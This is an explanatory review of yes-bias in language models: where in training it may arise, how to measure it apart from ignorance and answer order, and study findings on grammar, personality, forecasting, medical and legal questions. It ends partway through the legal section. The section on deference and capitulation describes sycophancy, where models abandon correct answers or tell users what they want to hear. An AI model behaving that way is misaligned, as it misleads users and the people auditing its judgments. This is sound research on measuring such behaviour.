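# Where yes-bias in language models comes from: pretraining text, fine-tuning examples or preference tuning

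## What is yes-bias, and where in training could it arise?

Yes-bias is a tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" more often than the content of the questions warrants. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied it in people for decades, and more recently researchers have looked for it in large language models.

A simple way to look for yes-bias is to ask about a statement and then about its opposite. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, asked Llama 2 70B, Meta's open model from 2023, "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". The model answered "true" both times. It also labelled "an albatross is a virus" as true. But it rejected "an albatross is not a living thing", so if the model has a pull towards "true", it is strong enough to decide some answers but not others.

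The organism pair has a flaw. In English, "Is an albatross not an organism?" can mean "surely it is one?", and then "yes" is the right answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a test of reasoning with words like "probable", gets round this by pairing "Is it true that...?" with "Is it false that...?". A consistent respondent says yes to exactly one of those. Yes to both is a contradiction whatever the facts about albatrosses are. No to both is a contradiction too, and a model that leans that way has a no-bias. (One bad pair proves little, since a model may simply have misread the "false". A bias is a lopsided pattern over many questions.)

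### Acquiescence in people

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick defined acquiescence in people as a tendency "to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content", and put its size at around 10% (quoted in Braun, 2025, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*). That is large enough to make survey results misleading. If a poll asks people whether they agree with a conspiracy theory, some who agree would also have agreed with the opposite statement, so the poll overstates how many believe the theory.

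Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), contrast two explanations for yes-bias in people. The more common explanation is social. People say yes to make a good impression, to avoid a quarrel, or because it is the safe reply to someone in authority. The other explanation is distributional. "Yes" may be the more frequent answer in the language that children and adults hear, and so become their default whether or not they want to please anyone.

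In people, the effect of language on yes-bias is hard to separate from the effect of wanting approval, because everyone learns language among other people. A language model that has only been pretrained is an informative test because it has learned from text, not from listeners' approval. If it still answers yes too often, then text alone is enough to produce a yes-bias.

The test has two weaknesses, though. Web text differs from the speech children hear, so a model without the bias would not prove that children get theirs from something other than that speech. The people who wrote the text were also under social pressure, and a model could copy the effects of that pressure without being under any itself.

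Yes-bias in people could also come from how they process sentences. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* summarises an account by the psychologists Knowles and Condon, who think that people automatically accept a statement in the course of understanding it, and reject it only in a second step that takes effort. On this account, a respondent who lacks the ability or motivation skips the second step and agrees with everything. If so, neither the interviewer nor the frequency of "yes" needs to contribute much to the bias.

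### How a model arrives at "yes"

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Is an albatross a bird?" it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over all other tokens. The software running the model then either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

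Researchers often read the probabilities directly instead of having the model write an answer. Calanzone and colleagues, for example, treat the probability of an affirmative token (such as "yes", "true" or "Y") as the probability that the model believes the statement. Researchers commonly express the balance between the two answers as the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example above, the ratio is 2 to 1, so the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are about 0.7. Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a negative number means "no" is more likely.

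Log-odds show how a model can learn something and still contradict itself. Suppose that what the model has learned about X adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" on "Is it true that X?" and subtracts 1 on "Is it false that X?", while a constant pull towards "yes" adds 1.5 to both. The totals are 2.5 and 0.5, so "yes" is the likeliest answer to both questions. If what the model has learned adds and subtracts 4 instead of 1, the totals become 5.5 and −2.5, and both answers are right, although the pull has not changed. In this simple picture, a yes-bias causes errors when what the model has learned only weakly favours the right answer.

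The "pull towards yes" may be more than one bias. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a "yes" is at once a verdict (the proposition holds), a particular word, and an option with a position on the page, often the first. Any of these could attract the model. Huang uses "verdict attachment" for a pull towards the affirmative verdict that remains once answer word, label and printed order are balanced out. Saying "yes" also doesn't always mean agreeing. One of Braun's prompts asks "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where answering "no" endorses the clause. A model with a pull towards the word "yes" and a model with a pull towards agreement would give opposite answers to this prompt.

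Yes-bias matters because people take a model's "yes" as a report of what the model holds true. Models now screen content and grade other models' work, often by answering only yes or no, or pass or fail. Huang objects to such uses because an audit that asks each question once can pass or fail a system for reasons unrelated to its values. Bhatt and Ivanova worry that the bias can also hide knowledge, since a model may give every true statement a higher probability of "yes" than every false one and still answer "yes" to all of them. The bias can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, since a model that always answers "yes" scores 80% on a test where 80% of the correct answers are "yes".

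### The stages of training

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and they sometimes publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each one.

In **pretraining**, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, using the tokens before it. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant.

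This objective rewards a model for matching frequencies. Suppose 60% of the yes/no questions in the text have the answer "yes". On a question about which the model has learned nothing, its best prediction is then a 60% probability of "yes". But if the software always picks the most likely token, it amplifies this imbalance, and the model answers "yes" to every such question.

In **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT), developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of example prompts and answers. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the model now imitates answers that people or other models wrote to show how an assistant should behave.

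**Preference tuning** uses a rater's judgments of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The rater may be a person or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Comparisons also give the model answers to move away from, whereas SFT only shows it what to write.

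Some developers add a fourth stage, mid-training, between pretraining and SFT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows sycophancy through the training of three model families, also measures a checkpoint taken after mid-training.

### Yes-bias, deference and capitulation

Much of the research that bears on yes-bias is about sycophancy, a broad term for telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy includes flattery and two behaviours that Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measure separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*.

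Deference is a shift in a model's answer towards a claim that someone states in the prompt. For example, a model defers if adding "I think the answer is B" above a multiple-choice question raises the probability that it answers B by more than a bare mention of B would. The claim can come from the user or from someone else, such as a professor the user cites or a stranger.

Capitulation happens later in the conversation, after the model has given its answer. The user writes "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and the model abandons the answer although the user has offered no new evidence.

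Yes-bias can occur without the user making a claim or raising an objection. When the whole prompt is "Is it true that X?", the user has expressed no view for the model to agree with. Huang therefore does not interpret even verdict attachment as sycophancy.

Yes-bias, deference and capitulation are separate tendencies, and they can favour opposite answers. If a user writes "I'm fairly sure the answer is no. Is X true?", deference favours "no" while yes-bias favours "yes". A model that abandons a correct "yes" when the user protests has capitulated by switching to "no", the opposite of what yes-bias favours. A model can also defer or capitulate on a question with options A to D, where yes-bias doesn't apply because "yes" is not an option.

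These behaviours also differ in how far they are mistakes. A specialist's stated answer is evidence, so a reader who knew nothing of the subject would be right to lean towards it. Changing an answer after "Are you sure?" is harder to justify, because the question includes no reason to change and no alternative answer. Answering "yes" too often across a set of neutral questions has no justification.

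An experiment showing that chatbots capitulate when users object does not show that they say "yes" too often, and the two behaviors may have unrelated causes. Capitulation is also harder to test in a base model, because it requires a conversation and the model was trained on conversations only as one kind of text among many. The experimenter has to set up a dialogue for the model to continue, and Yao and colleagues note that different studies have done this in different ways.

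### What each explanation predicts

Yes-bias could arise in pretraining, instruction fine-tuning or preference tuning. Yao and colleagues report that different studies have traced sycophancy to each of these stages.

If pretraining text is the source, base models should already show the bias, and models tuned from them should inherit it. The simplest mechanism is what Bhatt and Ivanova, using a term from earlier work, call common token bias, in which a model gives more probability to tokens that were more frequent in its training data. This applies the distributional explanation of human acquiescence to language models. It also predicts that "yes" outnumbers "no" in the text, particularly where an answer to a question belongs, which can be checked without running a model.

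If example answers are the source, the base model should show little yes-bias and the SFT checkpoint a good deal. A collection in which nine out of ten yes/no questions have the answer "yes" should produce a stronger bias than a balanced one, and rebalancing the collection should weaken it. The model could also learn the bias indirectly. If the example assistant always goes along with the request and never corrects a false premise, the model might pick up agreement as part of the role.

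If raters are the source, the bias grows during preference tuning, between the SFT checkpoint and the finished model. Raters would also have to choose the agreeable answer over the more accurate one often enough to affect training. This parallels the social explanation of yes-bias in people, and it is a widely held account of sycophancy, in which a model trained on approval learns to give answers that people approve of. It doesn't fully explain yes-bias in the narrow sense, because a user who asks "Is it true that X?" hasn't shown which answer would please them, as a user who states an opinion has. It is unclear why a rater should then prefer a wrong "yes" to a correct "no". Either raters would have to like affirmative answers as such, or the model would have to extend a habit of agreeing with people to questions where the user has stated no opinion.

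The stages can also interact, which complicates the predictions. RLHF scores answers that the model produces, so it can strengthen only what the model already does some of the time. A tendency to agree that is too weak to notice in the base model may produce the answers that raters reward, in which case pretraining and preference tuning both cause the bias. Preference tuning may also reduce a bias that SFT added, leaving no sign of it in the finished model.

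Later training can change a model's answers without changing its pull toward "yes". In the log-odds example above, the double "yes" vanished when the knowledge went from 1 to 4, with the pull still at 1.5. Yao and colleagues point out that tuned models tend to be more confident than their base models, so a drop in wrong answers after tuning may only reflect that added confidence. Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot is therefore a poor way to find the stage responsible, and it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Finding the stage requires testing the checkpoints in between, using a measure that separates the pull from the model's knowledge.

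## How can yes-bias be measured apart from ignorance, word preference and answer order?

The simplest measure of yes-bias is the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. Bhatt and Ivanova use this index. It runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for a model that always answers "yes".

The index only works if "yes" is the right answer to half the questions. If "yes" is right for 80% of them, a model that gets everything right scores +0.6, and a model that answers "yes" to half of them scores 0, although it has a strong bias toward "no". Bhatt and Ivanova keep one of their question sets balanced by building questions in pairs, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?".

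Yes-bias can also be measured on an unbalanced set, with a small change to the calculation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* subtracts a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "no" from its accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes". A model that always says "yes" gets 100% on the "yes" questions and 0% on the "no" questions, so it scores +1 whatever the mix of questions. On a balanced set, this difference equals the index.

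### Bias and ignorance

Suppose a model judges 100 true and 100 false statements, and says "yes" to 90 of the true ones and 60 of the false ones. The index is +0.5 and the accuracy is 65%. Neither number shows how many of the errors come from a lean towards "yes" and how many from not knowing the answers.

Signal detection theory separates yes-bias from ignorance. It assumes that each statement gives the respondent some amount of evidence that it is true, and that the respondent says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for true statements and another, centred lower, for false statements. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. If c is negative, weak evidence is enough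 for a "yes".

Two proportions are enough to estimate both. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false statements that do. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the example, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.6) is 0.25, which makes d' about 1.03 and c about −0.77.

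The theory also predicts how the model would do without the bias. In the notation of *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of "yes" is Φ(d'/2 − c) for a true statement and Φ(−d'/2 − c) for a false one, where Φ turns a position back into a proportion. If c were zero, the model would say "yes" to about 70% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones, so its accuracy would be about 70%. The bias therefore accounts for only about 5 of the 35 percentage points of error, and ignorance accounts for the rest.

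The index depends on both d' and c. If the same model learned more, so that d' rose to 3 while the criterion c stayed at −0.77, it would say "yes" to 99% of the true statements and 23% of the false ones. The index would fall from +0.5 to +0.22. Someone who compared the two checkpoints by the index alone would wrongly conclude that training had reduced the bias.

Accuracy can hide a bias, because models with opposite biases can be right equally often. Dong and colleagues tested whether two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, could decide when to call a software tool, and both were right about 65% of the time. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

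Dong and colleagues point out that the criterion's zero depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the model's threshold stays at 0 and its evidence for true statements centres on +1. If the false statements are absurd and centre on −2, the midpoint between the two centres is −0.5 and c is +0.5, which indicates a bias towards no. If they are plausible and centre on 0, the midpoint is +0.5 and c is −0.5, which indicates a bias towards yes. The criterion is therefore safest for comparing models on identical questions.

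Dong and colleagues get a fixed zero by asking about actions whose benefit they can calculate. A humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room, because it brings the air two steps closer to normal, and −2 in a dangerously wet one. For each score, they plot how often a model says using the tool is wise. The curve's steepness is the sensitivity, and the score at which "yes" reaches 50% is the criterion. Most yes/no questions have no such scale.

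The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, checked a related case in three open models by comparing the probabilities they gave to their right and wrong answers. The curve for right answers was wider in every condition, and the mismatch was larger in the two instruction-tuned models than in the one base model. When the widths differ, the calculated d' changes with the threshold. If the curve for false statements is 0.6 times as wide as the curve for true ones, raising the threshold by one standard deviation of the false-statement curve raises d' by 0.4, even though the model's knowledge has not changed. Cacioli did not use yes/no questions, so the size of the problem for those questions is unclear. Researchers who can read token probabilities can avoid the problem by trying many thresholds on the log-odds and plotting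 the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under that curve measures sensitivity without assuming bell curves.

Rates of 0% and 100% need a correction, because z is infinite there. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a common one, which adds 0.5 to each count of "yes" answers and 1 to each total. With this correction, a model that says "yes" to all 200 statements in the example has a c of about −2.6. With 2,000 statements it would have a c of about −3.3, so for such a model the criterion mostly reflects the length of the test.

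### Asking a claim and its opposite

Signal detection needs an answer key, which questions about values or personality don't have. Pairing each claim with its opposite avoids this problem, because the pair is balanced even if nobody knows which answer is right.

Huang describes a moral dilemma and asks "Do you APPROVE" of a course of action in one prompt and "Do you OPPOSE" it in another. Let p+ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p− the probability that it endorses the action when "no" is. Then

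z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

Here z is the model's stance (unrelated to the z of signal detection) and b is the bias. Both run from −1 to +1. Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve" 80% of the time (p+ = 0.8) and "yes" to "oppose" 50% of the time (p− = 0.5). Then z and b are both 0.3, so the model leans towards both the action and "yes". An unbiased model with the same stance would endorse the action 65% of the time under either wording. A model that always says "yes" has a b of 1 and a z of 0, because its answers carry no information about its stance. Across a pair, b equals the bias index.

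Psychologists have long done something similar with questionnaires. A test of neuroticism includes forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things", where agreement indicates the trait, and reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool", where agreement indicates its absence. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave such questionnaires to 56 instruction-tuned models. They describe each answer as

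answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias, and k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The trait pushes the two kinds of item apart and the bias pushes them the same way. So half the difference between the two averages gives the trait, as a distance from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives the bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4.2 on forward-keyed items and 3.4 on reverse-keyed ones has a trait score of 3 + ½(4.2 − 3.4) = 3.4 and a bias of ½(4.2 + 3.4) − 3 = 0.8.

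This is Huang's split in another form. Huang first recodes each answer by whether it endorses the action, and so adds where Meyer and colleagues subtract. Meyer and colleagues also halve the results. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, their bias is half of Huang's b, so the two papers' numbers can't be compared directly.

Meyer and colleagues derive a second test, which compares many models. If models differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward-keyed averages should have low reverse-keyed ones. If they differ mainly in bias, the two averages should rise together. When the correlation between the averages is ρ, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, so a correlation of +0.5 would mean 75%. The test works well for checking whether personality scores distinguish models, but poorly for detecting a shared yes-bias, because a bias of the same size in every model would contribute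 nothing to the differences between them.

Pairing questions doesn't by itself separate yes-bias from ignorance. In the earlier log-odds example, the pull towards "yes" stays at 1.5 while the model's knowledge rises from 1 to 4. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions go from 92% and 62% to almost 100% and 8%, so b falls from about 0.55 to 0.07. But half the sum of the log-odds is 1.5 in both cases. Using sums and differences of log-odds instead of probabilities therefore recovers the pull, provided that the pull adds a constant to the log-odds.

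Huang handles this by fitting a curve in which the log-odds of endorsing the action are (θ + m)/s when "yes" endorses it and (θ − m)/s when "no" does. The bias is m, and s measures how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. The stance θ comes from separate prompts that ask for ratings, such as how acceptable the action is from 0 to 10, so it doesn't depend on yes/no answers. A model can have a small b because m is small, or because s is so small that the model's answer is nearly certain on almost every dilemma. In the second case, the bias could show up on a harder set of dilemmas.

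All of this assumes that the two questions are true opposites. "Approve" and "oppose" are nearly opposites, but someone with no view could honestly answer "no" to both, and the formulas would count this as a bias toward "no". Huang assumes the two are opposites.

### Word, printed order and verdict

Even a perfect pair does not show whether a model favours a word or what the word means in context. Dong and colleagues found that most models were reluctant to say that using a tool was wise. They then reversed the question to "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" favoured action. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance was a preference for answering "no". The other 12 were still reluctant to act after correcting for that preference. Braun likewise found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

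Answer order is the easiest effect to separate. Huang asks each pair twice, once with the instruction to answer "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". A preference for the word "yes" has the same effect in both versions, while a preference for the first option favours "yes" in one and "no" in the other. If b is +0.5 when "yes" comes first and +0.1 when "no" does, the word preference is half the sum, 0.3, and the first-position preference is half the difference, 0.2.

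The remainder is still ambiguous, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang separates the two by having the model answer with a letter. One prompt asks for "A" for yes or "B" for no, and another swaps the letters. The model never has to write "yes", although the prompt still contains it. The following table shows how three imaginary models would answer if each followed a single rule.

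| Question and labels | Approves of the action | Always picks "A" | Always gives the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? A = yes, B = no | A | A | A |
| Approve? B = yes, A = no | B | A | B |
| Oppose? A = yes, B = no | B | A | A |
| Oppose? B = yes, A = no | A | A | B |

Huang also varies which verdict is listed first, which makes eight versions of each question. Verdict attachment is the average score over the eight, where an affirmative answer scores +1 and a negative answer scores −1. The affirmative answer endorses the action in half of the versions, is labeled "A" in half and comes first in half. The effects of stance, letter and position therefore cancel out, leaving the preference for affirming. Each of those three effects can be measured by reversing the sign of the score, before averaging, in the versions where the affirmative answer rejects the action, is labeled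 "B" or comes second, respectively.

An ordinary check, which only flips a yes/no question and perhaps the order of the options, can't isolate verdict attachment. "Yes" is the affirmative answer in every version, so the check measures the pull of the word plus the pull of the verdict. A model with a verdict attachment of +0.4 and an equally strong aversion to the word "yes" would look unbiased because the two cancel. Huang reports a case like this, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, with a word term near zero and a verdict attachment of +0.42.

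Luna's verdict attachment also depended on how the question was reversed, so it is not a fixed property of the model. When Huang replaced the one-word swap of "approve" and "oppose" with two fully rewritten questions, it fell to +0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Having the model answer with letters could also create a pull that is absent when it says "yes" or "no". Although the study made 1.35 million calls to models, the main analysis used only 18 moral dilemmas, so it is uncertain how far the numbers apply to factual questions.

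### When a model mishandles "not"

Many paired tests reverse a claim by adding "not". If a model gives the same answer with and without the "not", it says "yes" to a true claim and "yes" to its negation, exactly as a model with a strong yes-bias would. Llama 2's two "true" answers about whether an albatross is an organism fit either explanation. (Its "true" for "an albatross is a virus" involves no negation, so a missed "not" can't explain that one.)

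Including false claims helps separate yes-bias from a failure to notice the word "not". A model that always says "yes" accepts both a false claim and its negation. A model that misses the "not" says "yes" to both versions of a true claim but "no" to both versions of a false one, so its apparent biases cancel out. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* therefore uses plain and negated questions for both valid and invalid inferences, and reports the loss of accuracy under negation separately from the bias.

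Signal detection gives another check. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that a bias shifts the threshold for all items alike, so it can't push sensitivity (d') below chance. A model that misses every "not" does worse than chance on negated statements, because it accepts the false ones and rejects the true ones. A clearly negative d' on those statements therefore points to a problem with negation.

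Laubrock found that simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in all six base models, yet several of those models answered the statements badly. Post-training corrected their answers. A study that tested only true claims and their negations could mistake this improvement for a fall in yes-bias, and so misidentify the training stage responsible for the bias.

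The wording of a negation can matter more than its presence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compares "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that...?". The correct answers are the same, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of the first kind and 84.5% of the second. It may have treated the "not" questions as requests for agreement. Either way, the estimate of the model's bias depends heavily on which wording a researcher uses.

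A "yes" to a negative question can also be hard to score, because someone who doesn't agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) had eight models answer questions in six languages with a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no", then scored each reply by its first word and separately by the whole sentence. The two scores differed for 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?".

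Reversing a claim with an ordinary opposite instead of a negation avoids much of this trouble. When Meyer and colleagues repeated their test using only reverse-keyed personality items that contained no negation, the correlations hardly changed.

### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

A tuned model usually answers a yes/no question, while a base model may continue the text in some other way, for example with another question. Bhatt and Ivanova therefore use token probabilities instead of generated text. They add up the probabilities of the tokens for "yes", do the same for "no", and record the word with the larger total as the answer.

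Measuring the log-odds of "yes" against "no" gives every model an answer to every question, but the answers may not be comparable between models. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 2% and "no" 1%, while its tuned version gives them 60% and 30%. The log-odds are identical, but the base model would rarely write either word. Reporting the combined probability of "yes" and "no" alongside the bias would show how much of the model's behaviour the measurement covers.

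One problem with scoring generated text is that some replies contain no usable answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 7B gave neither "yes" nor "no" 61.5% of the time. Dropping such replies can skew the results if they are not a random sample. In one of Huang's configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strict scoring program failed to read about a third of the yes/no replies, nearly all because the answer was in bold or italics. It failed more often on dilemmas where the model's stance was weak, and bias has the most effect on those dilemmas.

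Sampling answers and reading token probabilities give fairly similar results for tuned models with a restricted choice of answers. Huang compared the two methods in two open models and found that the log-odds from sampled answers closely tracked those from token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues found their main pattern with both methods. Neither study tested base models, where the gap is likely to be wider. For closed models, researchers often have to sample many answers. *RBCorr* (2026), a paper on correcting response bias, warns that this may be less precise.

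Prompt format is harder to equalise. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model has usually not learned what these tokens mean. If each model gets its usual format, any difference in bias could come from the format rather than the training. If both get plain text, the tuned model is working outside the format it was trained on. Laubrock cites research suggesting that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at the template's tokens, so leaving them out could hide part of the effect of tuning.

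Bhatt and Ivanova used plain text for both the base and tuned models. They gave each model either the bare question or a short instruction with two worked examples, one answered "yes" and one "no". Switching between these prompts turned a yes-bias into a no-bias in some model families, so comparing training stages in a single format can mislead. A better comparison would test both models on several plain-text prompts, then test the tuned model again in its own template. If the tuned model's bias changes as much between formats as it differs from the base model's, researchers can't attribute the difference to training.

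## Do language models in fact say yes too often?

Some models answer "yes" too often and others answer "no" too often. The first studies to report a yes-bias tested a few models from 2022 and 2023. Later studies of more models have found biases in both directions, sometimes in the same model when the wording changed.

### Judging grammar

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half were correct, but the models said "yes" 74.7% of the time over ten repetitions of each sentence. The rate was 60.0% for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human-written or highly rated text, 89.1% for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, and 75% for ChatGPT.

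The study also gives each model's accuracy, so the signal detection formulas apply:

| Model | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 69% | 51% | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 95% | 84% | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 68% | 0.4 | −0.7 |

All three models were about equally bad at telling good sentences from bad ones, and differed mainly in how readily they said "yes". The jump between the two davinci models looks like an effect of RLHF, but the jump depends on how the models had to answer.

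Dentella and colleagues had also tested 80 people, who pressed C for "correct" or N for "not correct", whereas the models replied in their own words. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, gave the models the prompt the people had seen. The yes-bias disappeared in text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and remained only in text-davinci-002, which had said "yes" least often. Both davinci models were still close to chance, so better grammar doesn't explain the change. Since "C" still affirms that the sentence is correct, a pull towards affirming should have survived the switch to letters, unlike a pull towards the word "yes".

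Hu and colleagues also question the original study's answer key. For example, it counts sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the people accepted them. If more than half of the sentences are acceptable English, a "yes" rate of 60% may not be a bias, though a rate of 89% is hard to explain this way.

In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella mostly dispute whether the models know grammar, but one of their objections also applies to the yes-bias. Hu and colleagues had scored the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a "C", though the model was probably continuing a sentence rather than judging one. If such replies were common, the balanced results would partly reflect stray letters rather than judgments, but Leivada and colleagues quote only this one case.

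The original team later tested ChatGPT-4 on four of the eight types of sentence, and it still said "yes" too often. It was right about 93.5% of the grammatical sentences and 80% of all sentences, which leaves about 66% for the ungrammatical ones. It therefore said "yes" to roughly 64% of a balanced set. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025) concludes that ChatGPT-4 lacks the yes-bias of the earlier models because it beat chance on ungrammatical sentences, but a model can do that and still say "yes" too often. Its d' was about 1.9 and its criterion about −0.5, not far from ChatGPT's −0.7 on the full set, so most of the improvement came from better telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

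### Personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires produced similar early results. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave three models a 50-item questionnaire and compared them with about a million people who had taken it online. The models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

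Sühr and colleagues measure this with an "agree bias", which is twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' formula. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent who always fully agrees scores 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. A score of 1.5 means the model's answers are 0.75 points too high on average. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

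Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models instead of three and found that some were biased toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing. Models that agreed more with forward-keyed items also agreed more with reverse-keyed ones, with correlations between +0.61 and +0.81 across the five personality traits. In people, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82. Response bias therefore accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. (These percentages describe differences between respondents, not the share of answers that are wrong.) Five models gave the same number in reply to every item.

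If models were equally likely to lean towards agreeing or disagreeing, three randomly chosen models would all lean towards agreeing one time in eight. Finding three models that all lean that way is therefore weak evidence about models in general.

Models also agree with flattering statements about themselves, which is easy to mistake for a yes-bias on a questionnaire with few reverse-keyed items. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 described itself as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic when it saw 20 items at once than when it saw one. The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations. The researchers then reversed every item, so that the desirable response was, for example, to disagree with "I am not kind". If agreement alone had caused the shift, it should have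 changed direction on most traits. It kept its direction but shrank by about half, so agreement can explain at most part of it.

### Forecasts and medical questions

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked twelve models how likely the events in 31 forecasting-tournament questions were. The average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the overestimate may be a machine version of acquiescence.

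Thirty-one questions are too few to settle this. If the events had an average chance of 57%, about 18 should have happened, but there would still be roughly a one in ten chance of 14 or fewer. The 1,007 forecasts don't help much, because they all concern the same 31 outcomes. The models nearly always replied with a number, so a preference for the word "yes" can't have caused the high forecasts. The models may instead have overestimated how often newsworthy events happen.

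*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) includes a Swedish version of PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". Many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe". This raised their scores, because "yes" is the correct answer to a disproportionate number of the questions. Newer models tended to have a weaker yes-bias and so scored lower.

### Legal questions

Braun's study, which may be the one readers most often contrast with these results, concludes that models have a bias towards "no". Braun gave five models nine tasks based on legal texts, seven in English and one each in German and Polish. A neutral prompt asked, for example, "What kind of clause is this?" and offered the answers "Valid" and "Void". Other prompts asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

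In English, replacing the neutral question with "Is this clause valid?" increased the number of answers equivalent to "void" in all five models, by between 31% and 203%. For Mistral Small 24B, the number rose from 690 to 2,088 out of 3,394. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The models may have given more negative answers because the yes/no question removed a preference for the first option, rather than because they favoured "no". In the neutral prompt, the option that later became "yes" always came first, and the models chose it between 52% and 88% of the time. Braun reports that correct negative answers often increased more than incorrect ones, which fits this explanation.

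Braun's other evidence comes from the prompts with "disagree", where "no" endorses the first option. A consistent model should therefore say "no" wherever it had chosen the first option in answer to the neutral question. Braun instead compares the number of "no" answers with the number of second-option answers to the neutral question, and finds more "no" answers in four of the five models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, said "no" 1,390 times. Braun counts this as a 190% increase over the 479 times the model had chosen the second option, but it is only about half the 2,915 times the model had chosen the first.

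Comparing "agree" with "disagree" avoids the neutral prompt altogether. For a consistent model, the two "yes" rates add up to 100%. Braun's English counts give the following:

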